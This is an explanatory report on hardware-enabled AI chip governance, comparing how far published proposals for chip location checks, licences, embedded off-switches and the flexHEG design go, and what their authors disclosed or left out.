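# What hardware-enabled AI governance research has published and withheld

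## What can researchers on AI chip governance publish or withhold?

Hardware-enabled AI governance is the proposal to build features into AI chips, or into the equipment around them, that can prove or restrict what an owner does with the chips. These chips are accelerators, which are built for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in large data centres. Proponents focus on them because the most advanced AI models need them in huge numbers and few companies can make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would affect few other chips.

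Governments that regulate AI by computing power have so far relied on developers' own figures. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) poses a systemic risk. Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that none of the EU, the US or the UK had an independent technical means of checking such figures. Export controls restrict where a chip may go, but they also give officials no way to see where it went after the sale.

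A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or around a chip that verifies or restricts how its owner uses it. O'Gara and colleagues also count network cards and switches as relevant hardware, and note that some mechanisms may need only a firmware update, not new chips. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device, and the device will usually accept it only if the manufacturer has signed it.

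### A chip that proves where it is

Suppose an American company sells an AI chip to a data centre in Malaysia on the condition that the chip stays there. O'Gara and colleagues describe how its location could be verified. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has. The server checks the signature against the matching public key and measures how long the reply took.

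The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip took *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 km of the server. Real traffic is slower because cables take detours and networks get congested, and researchers have proposed several formulas for estimating distance more accurately from delay. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer than the speed of light allows.

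Location verification fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key, because a laptop beside the landmark server could then answer for a chip in another country. Most of the field's vocabulary describes ways to prevent or detect this.

The first piece is the root of trust, the component whose keys and first code all later security checks rely on. In one definition from *roots of trust*, a glossary entry by the US standards institute NIST, it is a starting point that users trust implicitly. According to Ansari, the root of trust on Nvidia's H100 accelerator rests on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature before running it.

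Attestation extends that trust to someone far away through a device's signed report of its identity, firmware and settings. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. An *attester* (here the chip) produces evidence about itself, a *verifier* appraises the evidence, and a *relying party* (here perhaps an export-control office) acts on the result. The evidence typically includes measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the device's code. The verifier compares them with reference values, the fingerprints that the vendor says the device should have. If someone has altered the Malaysian chip's firmware so that it signs replies on behalf of other chips, the fingerprint should no longer match.

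Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data and code from the machine's operator while they are in use, by keeping them in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group at the Linux Foundation, says that a data owner must still trust at least the hardware maker and whoever is responsible for the code inside that area.

A secure enclosure is a casing that guards a chip against physical tampering by its owner, either by revealing the tampering or by responding to it, for example by erasing the chip's keys. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that commercial security features do not typically stop a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. Export controls are mainly concerned with this kind of attacker.

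The same mechanisms can support a claim about how much computation a training run used. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which meters on the chip count clock cycles or another sign of activity, and the chip signs the count. The verifier adds up the chips' operation counts and checks that the total stays below an agreed limit. The total is of little use unless the verifier also knows which chips took part, because a developer could leave some out or spread the work across several data centres.

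Either claim can be used for verification alone or also for enforcement. CNAS proposed a security module that would block a chip from operating without an up-to-date licence. A regulator could then decline to renew the licence of a chip that had failed to prove its location.

Simpler location checks are already in commercial use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the US to use its monitoring tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

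### Six layers of disclosure

A team working on the Malaysian chip could publish only an argument for having it, or everything, including the record of attempts to break it. The scale below, devised for this report, sorts what a team publishes by what a stranger could do with it.

| Layer | What the team publishes | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy case | Why the mechanism is worth having and whom it would bind | Argue about the aim |
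| 2. Requirements and threat model | What the mechanism must achieve, and against which attackers | Criticise the targets and the assumptions |
| 3. Architecture | The main components and how they work together | Find structural faults, compare rival designs |
| 4. Buildable specification | Exact formats, algorithms, tolerances and circuits | Rebuild it independently |
| 5. Source code or hardware design files | The material from which the team makes the product | Audit it and, if the licence allows, change it |
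| 6. Test results | Measured performance and the weaknesses found | Judge whether the claims hold |

People can make and dispute the policy case for on-chip controls without engineering details. CNAS argued that smugglers were already moving AI chips past export controls, and that controls built into the chips could be narrower and do less damage to American firms. A Malaysian official could dispute this argument without understanding cryptography. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since many states would refuse to give another country that much leverage.

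Requirements for the location check would specify how precisely and how often the chip has to prove its position, and the threat model would specify who might try to fake that position. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, while Ansari sorts attackers into commercial actors, non-state groups and nation-states. An outsider can find problems at this stage. For example, each millisecond of unexplained delay can add as much as 150 km to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be, so a data centre close to a border may be unable to meet a requirement to identify the right country, however good the chip is.

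The account of challenges, signatures and landmark servers given earlier is an architecture. So is the outline of flexHEG, a proposed design that would put an accelerator and a small auditable processor together inside a secure enclosure. Architectures can support quite detailed criticism. Working from published descriptions, Ansari compared three ways of metering computation:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would provide redundancy, but they would have no single tamper-proof boundary around them.
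- One processor in an enclosure, as in flexHEG, would be easier to harden physically, but it would be a single point of failure.
- The performance counters already on today's chips would be the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware interfaces can reach them.

The comparison did not depend on anyone's source code, but an engineer could not have used it to build any of the three. The attestation framework of Birkholz and colleagues deliberately stops at the same level of detail. It defines roles and messages but does not specify a protocol, so two companies could both follow it and build incompatible products.

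A buildable specification fixes the details that implementers would otherwise choose themselves. For the location check, it would set the length of the challenge, the signature algorithm, the time allowed for a reply and what the chip does when a landmark server stops responding. A second team could then build a compatible chip or server without asking the first team for details.

Some parts of a design can reach this level of detail before others. Ansari reports a circuit-level proposal by James Petrie, one of the flexHEG researchers, for off-switches embedded in a chip. The signature check in each block would need about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100, an estimate that engineers can check or try to lower.

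Source code and design files allow an audit. A reader could check whether the firmware that answers the landmark server also sends out something it shouldn't, such as a list of the customer's jobs. But the reader also needs to confirm that the device in the rack runs the published code. One way is to compile the code, fingerprint the result and compare it with the reference value, which works only if the same source reliably produces the same file. An outsider who is free to change the firmware may still be unable to run the new version, because the chip accepts only code that the manufacturer has signed.

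Private signing keys fall outside the scale. These designs depend on the keys staying secret, however much else the team publishes.

Test results would show how far off the location estimates were in real networks, how often a faked reply got through and what it cost an attacker to extract a key. Partial results can lead readers to trust a method too much. For example, Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but adds that no one had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their workloads.

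The layers do not have to be published in order. Intel has never released the full hardware design of SGX, its trusted execution environment for ordinary processors, but outside researchers have published several attacks on it, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Other projects release their code, but no outsider ever tests it.

### Readable, promised and released

The word "open" describes three different situations in this field. One is a paper that anyone can read. Most of the technical proposals appear as free preprints, but free access gives readers few rights to reuse them. According to *Reuse Requests*, a help page of the preprint server arXiv, the overwhelming majority of papers there carry a licence that grants no further permission for reuse. Copyright covers the text and figures but not the ideas, so an engineer may generally build what a paper describes, unless a patent prevents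 it. Copying a code listing from the paper's appendix into a product generally needs permission.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write that flexHEG devices "would have to be made fully open source and auditable" if all parties are to trust them. This requirement for a future product belongs to the second layer of the scale. It gives outsiders no code to audit and does not bind whoever eventually builds the device.

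The third situation is an actual release under an open licence, for which the standards are fairly exact. The usual reference for software is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006). It requires a licence that lets people modify the program and pass it on, and that does not exclude any group of people or any field of use. The source must also come in the form that a programmer would prefer to work with, which rules out deliberately obfuscated code. If a firm showed its location firmware only to approved auditors, or let everyone read it but barred competitors from using it, the disclosure might be useful, but the firmware would not be open source.

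The Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA) *Definition* requires that anyone be able to study, modify, distribute, make and sell the design. It also requires the files to be in the preferred format for making changes, so a picture of a circuit in a PDF is not enough.

A release may also cover only part of a system. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program customers install on their servers to use Nvidia's tool is open source, and that it sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Access to the program's code does not give customers the code of the cloud service.

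### Who has something to disclose

The five kinds of actor in this field have different things to publish or withhold. Think tanks mostly have arguments and outline designs. CNAS announced its 2024 report, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, as joint work with another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Academics contribute surveys, protocols and attacks. Ansari works at the University of Chester, and the paper by O'Gara and colleagues grew out of an August 2024 workshop that brought hardware-security researchers together with people from machine learning and policy. Public funders can set conditions on what grantees release; the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the flexHEG reports. Start-ups may have prototypes and a commercial reason to protect them. Chip vendors such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel hold the chip designs, firmware and signing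 keys, and CNAS expected them to do the large majority of the development work. The groups overlap. Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the first flexHEG paper, and Petrie worked on both flexHEG and the workshop paper.

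## What have the reports on on-chip mechanisms disclosed and left out?

CNAS and the RAND Corporation, another American think tank, both published reports on hardware-enabled mechanisms in January 2024. Over the next two years, a small group of researchers wrote more detailed papers on individual mechanisms: a licence that a chip needs to run, a check on the chip's location, and an off-switch inside its circuits.

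When a detail is missing from one of these works, the author often never knew it, either because only a chip company does or because nobody had built the device that would have supplied it. Deliberate withholding is less common. The reason for a gap determines who could close it. An author can release a withheld file, but only Nvidia can publish the layout of an Nvidia chip, and nobody can publish test results for hardware that does not exist.

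### Broad surveys in January 2024

CNAS cited products already on sale as evidence that on-chip governance was feasible. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone. Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many multiplayer games use a Trusted Platform Module, a security device in the player's computer, to prevent cheating. According to CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features its policies would need.

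Anyone can check these examples, but they are weak evidence about smugglers. A company with thousands of smuggled AI chips might spend millions of dollars on laboratory equipment, while someone who cheats at a video game will not. CNAS made a similar reservation, and its three adversarial settings differ partly in how much attackers spend. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still hope that nobody notices. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not care who knows. The attacker could be a company dodging a regulation or a hostile state.

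The engineering part of the report is an example architecture built around the licence-checking security module. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain this module, which would also stop the chip from running unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date. Owners would therefore have to install security patches. CNAS wrote that existing chips had some but not all of these components, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. An outsider can't check that estimate without knowing how much of the module each firm already has.

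CNAS offered the architecture to "motivate further investigation" and did not include a detailed design because nobody had produced one. A small part of the idea already worked. A press article that CNAS (2024) carried on its website later that month mentions a November 2023 demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential threats, and the start-up Mithril Security.

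CNAS also proposed a staged rollout. Firmware updates could add an early form of licence to chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. Manufacturers would then make chips tamper-evident, so that an inspector could see if someone had interfered with them. Later generations of chips would be fully tamper-proof, which would make inspections less necessary.

Some of CNAS's recommendations would lead to more secrecy and others to more openness. CNAS wanted the Department of Commerce to work out the required security features by analysing possible attackers with the intelligence agencies, and officials would be very unlikely to publish all of that analysis. It also wanted to reward chip firms for their research with promises about export markets, such as a commitment not to extend controls to new countries. The results of that research would presumably stay inside the firms. But CNAS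 also recommended a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security hardware on today's AI chips, and asked NIST to create technical standards and reference implementations (working examples that other firms can follow).

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, started from a problem in export law. Its subtitle refers to exempting products from two export-control classifications. A firm might be able to sell a chip with the right built-in restrictions where it could not sell an ordinary one.

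O'Gara and colleagues describe two of the RAND proposals. In the first, called a *fixed set*, a manufacturer joins chips into a pod with fast internal connections and slow external ones. The owner can use the pod but would struggle to combine many pods to train a large model. The second is a licensing scheme with three parts: a licence, a meter that tracks the chip's use, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out.

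Kulp and colleagues listed what the meter might count: memory transfers, which track the movement of a model's weights and training data; traffic between chips, which suggests that work is spread over several of them; and clock cycles, which show only how heavily someone is using the hardware. A regulator could use the list to choose a meter, and a critic could use it to dispute that choice, but neither could build the meter from it.

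### Licences and location checks in detail

Petrie (2024) thought the CNAS and RAND surveys had covered the field too broadly to go into the details of one licensing design. His paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out the simplest scheme he could devise, which a manufacturer might deliver to chips already in use through a firmware update. He called it a "somewhat opinionated best guess" about how to do the job quickly.

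His licence is a small file with three entries: the identity of the chip, a number for the licence and the amount of use it allows, in clock cycles. The example in the paper allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eleven and a half days on a chip running at a billion cycles a second. The regulator signs the file, and the chip then goes through these steps:

1. At start-up, the chip checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and looks in its memory for an unused licence.
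2. It accepts a licence only if the file names this chip, has a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, grants a sensible allowance and carries the regulator's signature.
3. It records the licence number securely and adds the new cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts the allowance down as it works. At zero it halts until it finds another valid licence.

A firmware engineer at a chip company could start work from this description, but an engineer elsewhere would soon get stuck. Petrie explained that the difficulty of the work would depend on details of the chips' architecture that were "not publicly available". For evidence about real chips, he used Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, in which Nvidia says that the chip checks its firmware and is protected against a return to older versions. Petrie inferred that the H100 must have some memory that its owner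 cannot easily rewrite, since it has to store a record of the oldest firmware it may accept. A licensing scheme could record used licences in the same kind of memory.

He did not know how much room was left in that memory, but guessed that it might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit, a hundred bits would cover weekly licences for a little under two years. Nvidia's engineers could presumably have found out quickly how many bits were free.

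Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, but called the estimate rough because he had so few details about the chips. There was a precedent in Nvidia's 2021 restriction of cryptocurrency mining on its GeForce graphics cards. He thought licensing would probably be simpler than that because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing.

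Petrie discussed eight classes of attack, including reuse of a licence, tampering with the meter and theft of the regulator's signing key. He followed RAND in prioritising attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. He also took from RAND the idea that a chip could compare several meters to detect tampering with one. He did not say how to stop someone disabling the mechanism that halts the chip, only that the defence would depend on the implementation. He conceded at the outset that a firmware scheme would remain vulnerable to physical attacks, though he expected these to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

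Petrie did propose some secrecy for after a company had built the scheme, when a bug-bounty programme could pay researchers who found flaws and disclosed them privately. Auditors and attackers with no ties to the chip makers would test the design, because the makers might care more about low costs and undisturbed customers than about security. Private disclosure would apply only to flaws in the finished product, and the paper contains no sign that Petrie left any flaws out of it. He also suggested that governments might relax export controls on the chips if nobody found significant bugs. This seems riskier, because it would give a manufacturer a reason to make bugs hard to look for.

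Petrie's acknowledgements show how small the field was. He thanked Aarne, first author on the CNAS report, and Kulp, first author on the RAND report, for their advice. He also thanked Asher Brass, who wrote a paper with Aarne on location checks the same year.

That paper, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, compared three ways of locating the chip in Malaysia. The chip could use GPS to find its position to within about 3 to 100 metres, but an attacker can fake GPS signals for as little as $200. It could report nearby phone masts and wifi routers, which would place it within about 50 to 500 metres in most cities, but this relies on insecure infrastructure and typically requires an antenna. Timing the chip's exchanges with landmark servers locates it only to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres. Brass and Aarne still recommended the timing method because it is harder to fake and probably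 needs no new hardware.

They also narrowed the task from locating a chip anywhere in the world, which still had several unsolved parts, to showing that it is outside a restricted country. This is easier, and they thought manufacturers should probably add the ability as soon as possible. A case study of Japan and China used real measurements of internet delay from the company WonderNetwork to illustrate how a regulator might test an owner's claim. These measurements give the architecture some empirical support, but they describe the network and don't show how well an actual accelerator would protect its key while answering the server.

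Brass and Aarne discussed attacks on the timing and possible defences in separate parts of the paper. They admitted that adversaries with moderate or advanced technical skills could still manipulate the results, for example by using a faster connection than the verifier had allowed for. They expected the scheme to deter most other adversaries.

They declared two matters out of scope: how a chip would lock itself in a forbidden region, and exactly where to put the landmark servers. Without the server locations, their cost estimate is hard to judge. They expected a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a later news article, reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, which comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million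 annually. Both estimates are small beside the cost of a large AI data centre, but they may assume networks of different sizes, and a reader can't tell which is more accurate.

Transformer also reported a disagreement about timing. Some people thought a quick rollout was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two or three years. Petrie, by then at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the key needed for location tracking, citing Nvidia's public documentation as he had in 2024. By one IAPS estimate, a systematic rollout could take as little as six months.

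Because an owner might copy that key, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes that verifiers identify a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their proof of concept recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but the result is preliminary because a real scheme might have to distinguish millions of chips. Tee and Happel could start working on this weakness because the basic design and its dependence on keys were public.

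### Opening the mechanism without opening the chip

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper from December 2024, returned to the difficulty of targeting export controls well. The more technical paper by O'Gara and colleagues followed in May 2025. It describes four mechanisms and lists the likely attacks and open research questions for each. It covers location checks, licences, and ways to verify what a training run involved and how many chips took part. O'Gara and colleagues also presented it in a ten-minute talk at a machine-learning conference workshop that July.

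The four lists contain 24 open questions. Some are narrow, such as how to replace a broken chip in a fixed set without letting in an unauthorised one. Others are fundamental, such as how secure memory could stop owners from reading a chip's private key. Publishing lists like these is useful because it shows other researchers where their work would help.

O'Gara and colleagues discussed attacks on each mechanism in general terms. One concern about the fixed set is that a few compromised devices could connect pods that are supposed to be separate. An attacker would need to tamper with only those devices, whereas evading a licence might require tampering with every chip.

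Testing is harder for researchers outside the chip companies. Much of the research on protecting hardware from tampering deals with small, low-power devices such as smart cards. AI accelerators draw hundreds of watts, so an enclosure has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. O'Gara and colleagues warned that researchers may struggle to test existing protections on AI chips unless the chip designers cooperate. They suggested using FPGAs instead, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A university could use an FPGA to test a mechanism's logic, but probably not to find out whether an enclosure works around an H100.

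O'Gara and colleagues also saw a good case for making the mechanisms fully open source, because AI developers could then check that no data left the chip without their knowledge. They cited the Clipper chip as a warning of what happens when people don't trust a mechanism. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in the 1990s for telecommunications equipment, with a back door that let government agencies listen to voice messages. Objections about privacy and about weaknesses that might cause leaks kept it from being widely used.

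But they also thought chip designers could reasonably fear that open designs would help people steal their intellectual property or get around security features. As a compromise, they proposed releasing information about how the mechanism works and nothing else about the chip. This is an explicit reason for withholding information, but it applies to products that chip companies might one day make. The paper itself has no finished mechanism, so there were no details of one to withhold for this reason.

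Their compromise would suit a mechanism that is separate from the rest of the chip, such as a security processor with a few well-documented connections. It works less well for the off-switch that Petrie proposed four months later.

### The off-switch as a test case

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) addressed the physical attacks that his firmware scheme was vulnerable to. A licence check in one place gives an attacker a single target, so the new design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block checks for authorisation independently and controls a simple operation that the chip needs. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them.

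Suppose the data centre in Malaysia had chips of this kind. When a chip powers up, each block has an allowance of zero and generates a random number, called a nonce. The data centre sends the nonces to the authoriser, perhaps an American regulator, which signs a licence for each nonce that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry, increases its allowance, and then subtracts one for each operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job, such as adding numbers or routing data packets.

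If someone smuggles the chip out of Malaysia, the authoriser stops issuing licences. It doesn't need to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

Petrie's threat model is more specific than those in the January 2024 reports. He aims to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main adversary he considers is a secret non-government project with hardware experts and about $1 billion. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that holds the chips and attacks them openly. The blocks must also be safe for legitimate owners, so nobody should be able to use them to steal data, alter a computation or shut down authorised chips.

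Parts of the design are specified in enough detail to build. The nonce has 128 bits, and the signature uses ECDSA, a standard algorithm. The estimate of 40,000 transistors for each block comes from a compact ECDSA circuit that other researchers had already published. A published design for the random-number generator needs only about 70 transistors.

Petrie gave his working in enough detail for readers to find an error, which they could not have done if the paper had only outlined the mechanism. A block must not repeat a nonce that already has a licence, or its owner could use the old licence again. Petrie put the chance of a repeat at about 10^-25, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. But the inputs he lists (a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years) multiply to only 3.65 trillion. The error is harmless because the real chance is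 about ten times smaller than the one he gave.

An engineer who wanted to build the off-switch would still have to settle a good deal:

- Someone must choose which operations the blocks control on a particular accelerator. Petrie advises placing the blocks where the circuits have some time to spare, and only the chip's designers know where that is.
- The number of blocks is open. Petrie's size estimate assumes 10,000, but he also expects the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which fits roughly a thousand blocks. Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes each would take 160 kilobytes.
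- The chip needs a way to collect the nonces and return each licence to the right block. Petrie suggests that a small controller already on the chip could do this, but gives no message format.
- Each licence adds "a specified amount" to the allowance, and the paper does not fix the amount. A small one would cut off a smuggled chip sooner but leave a legitimate data centre less time to repair a broken connection to the authoriser.
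- The circuits need code. Hardware engineers describe a circuit in register-transfer-level (RTL) code before turning it into a physical layout. Petrie mentions making several layouts from "the main RTL design", but the paper includes no RTL.

The paper also doesn't report a simulation or a prototype. Petrie took the component sizes from circuits that others designed for other purposes, and he gives no measurements of how thousands of blocks would behave together on a fast accelerator. He expected that the blocks might complicate the chip's physical design and that faults in them could prevent legitimate use. He also wrote that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that this design would need substantial work from leading accelerator companies.

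It seems nearly certain from this that the chip was never built. It is less clear whether Petrie wrote any RTL, since he could have done so without releasing it. He does not mention withholding anything, and a phrase about a "main" design may only describe what a future team would write.

The paper covers ten classes of attack, seven on the chip and three on the outside systems that issue licences. Petrie lists countermeasures for each. For instance, he suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence, to protect against theft of the authoriser's keys. He also sketches extra blocks that avoid public-key cryptography, and others that use no cryptography at all, in case an opponent has made a secret advance in breaking codes. The paper treats weaknesses more fully than his first one did, but it consists entirely of reasoning and gives no basis for estimating what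 an attack on one block would cost, let alone on most of them.

In one of the ten attacks, someone in the design team or the factory could add a hidden way around the blocks before the chip reaches its owner. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart and photographing a sample of the manufactured chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed countermeasures to tampering during design and manufacture. It found that no single technique gave sufficient protection and argued for several layers of defence. If this is right, publishing the security block's design would not be enough to show that a manufactured chip has not been tampered with.

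The off-switch also shows the limit of the compromise that O'Gara and colleagues proposed. A chip company could publish the complete design of the security block and keep the rest of the accelerator secret. Outsiders could then study the block for flaws, but they could not tell whether some route through the chip bypasses the blocks. To rule out such a route, Petrie proposes auditing the chip's physical layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path for computation and data. Chip companies want to protect the layout most, so in practice a few approved auditors would probably have to inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else would have to trust them.

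### The six works compared

The table places the works on the scale of six layers, from policy case to test results.

| Work | Layers it covers | Treatment of weaknesses | Main gap and its likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, on-chip governance (January 2024) | Policy case, threat model in outline, architecture | Named in general | Detailed design of the security module: never built |
| RAND working paper (January 2024) | Policy case, architecture | Some analysed, such as meter tampering | Details of one licensing design: a broad survey did not go into them |
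| Petrie, firmware licensing (April 2024) | Policy case, requirements and threat model, architecture, part of a buildable specification | Analysed, with defences for most attacks | Fit with real chips: not known to the author |
| IAPS, location verification (2024) | Policy case, requirements and threat model, architecture, some network measurements | Analysed, with possible defences | Map of landmark servers: left for later work |
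| O’Gara and colleagues, four mechanisms (May 2025) | Policy case, threat model, architecture | Analysed in general terms for each mechanism | Answers to 24 research questions: not known to the authors |
| Petrie, off-switch (September 2025) | Policy case, requirements and threat model, architecture, part of a buildable specification | Analysed in detail, without tests | Circuit code and prototype: apparently never built |

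## How much of the flexHEG design has been published?

Petrie's firmware licence and off-switch are both designed only to stop a chip whose owner lacks permission to use it. FlexHEG is a more general proposal. Its guarantee processor, a small computer beside the accelerator, would run whatever checks the owner or a group of governments had chosen, and an update could replace those checks later. Five documents from August 2024 to June 2025 explain the architecture at length and specify a few protocols in some detail, but an engineer could not build the processor or its enclosure from them.

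### From a memo to a three-part report

The series begins with two documents from August 2024. *Memo* is a short appeal to research teams and funders. *Interim Report*, by Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple, describes the same proposal more fully. Ammann and Dalrymple worked at ARIA, and Dalrymple came up with the original concept.

The *Memo* sets two conditions. Nobody should be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the chip, and governments should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The device would have four layers: the processor, the inputs that tell it what the accelerator is doing, the tamper detection, and a power source that keeps the protections running when someone unplugs the chip. A colour code shows how mature each technology was, from level 2 to level 6 on a standard technology readiness scale, with level 7 as the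 goal for all of them. One suggestion is to use nanothermite, which gives off intense heat when it ignites. A powered circuit would hold back the ignition, so cutting the power would destroy the chip. The memo gives the end of 2025 as a feasible date for prototypes. Funders may reuse its text, but it does not mention open source.

In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues required the design and the checks to be fully open source so that outside auditors could confirm that the device had no backdoor. They also expected that chip owners could compile the firmware from source and that anyone could study the system for vulnerabilities. They listed 18 objectives, assessed a possible design against each, and ended with 11 groups of unsolved questions, such as which processor to use and how secure the best existing enclosures were. They also published some of their working, such as a footnote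 calculation that a copper casing 2 cm thick would leave a 700-watt chip about 42°C hotter than the outside of the casing.

ARIA then commissioned a three-part report, dated April 2025 and posted to arXiv that June. Part I is an overview by the same four people. *Part II*, by Petrie and Aarne (2025), covers the engineering. Part III covers international agreements and, according to Petrie and colleagues, includes a simple game-theoretic model of when such an agreement would last. In the model, an agreement is stable if a state that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed. The participants must also put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10% or more, and must not value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

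The new report renamed the "secure processor" the guarantee processor and dropped two suggestions for hiding parts of the design. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues had written that a manufacturer could obfuscate the processor within the accelerator's other circuits, and that obfuscating the system that collects information might help security. For a processor on the same chip as the accelerator, Petrie and Aarne propose separate blocks that outsiders could audit. They don't explain the change, but rival governments have to inspect the device, and hidden circuits would make that harder.

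The definition of flexHEG also widened, as an appendix to Part I explains. In Dalrymple's original version, the device would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules entirely by itself, with no software bugs and no possibility of tampering. It would not report to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no update could make devices report to a government.

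Petrie and colleagues concluded that important parts of this were probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't detect malicious intent. Nobody could justify fully trusting the device until it had been widely used, so early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. The *Memo* had presented avoiding registries and inspections as one of the design's advantages. Restricting future updates would require a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor" and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct.

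Under the wider definition, owners may send some information to others, either voluntarily or because a government compels them. The device can enforce rules automatically, but it can also be configured only to verify claims. Complete openness is probably less critical under this definition. A device that nobody ever inspects has to be flawless, and outsiders could be confident of that only if they had studied every part of it. A government that can also send inspectors might tolerate some closed parts.

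### The 25 requirements

Petrie and Aarne expanded the 18 objectives to 25 design goals, in six groups.

| Aim | Goals | What the device needs |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees about past and future work | 1–5 | General-purpose logic, access to the accelerator's data, accurate timekeeping, control over the accelerator's use, automatic checks |
| Security | 6–9 | Protection against non-invasive attacks, resistance to invasive ones, confidential and authenticated communication, confidential storage |
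| Updates | 10 | A secure update process |
| Trust that there are no backdoors | 11–13 | No backdoors for surveillance or control, no intentional security flaws, third-party verifiability of the system's integrity |
| Little burden on AI developers | 14–22 | Low extra cost and power use, compatibility with existing cooling, racks and connections, little effect on network speed, reliability or working methods, few false alarms, easy proof of compliance |
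| Deployment by 2027 | 23–25 | Readiness at large scale by 2027, compatibility with different accelerators, integration at short notice |

Goals 11 to 13 replaced a single line in the interim report about verifying the system's integrity. Goal 11 is that people can trust the device not to contain backdoors for secret surveillance or control. Goal 12 is that they can also trust it not to contain deliberate security flaws that would let insiders bypass the guarantees. Goal 13 is that third parties can verify that the system is operating as expected.

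These three goals are much vaguer than the one about cost. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. They don't say which files or components a third party must be able to inspect under goal 13, or what would count as passing. The list also omits an earlier objective, that nobody should be able to maliciously trigger the tamper response on many chips at once. Part I covers this danger only in a footnote, where Petrie and colleagues write that the tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

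### How the device would work

The guarantee processor would be much less powerful than the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to double-check the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It would also need a reliable clock, a random-number generator and defences against voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply while the chip is checking a signature.

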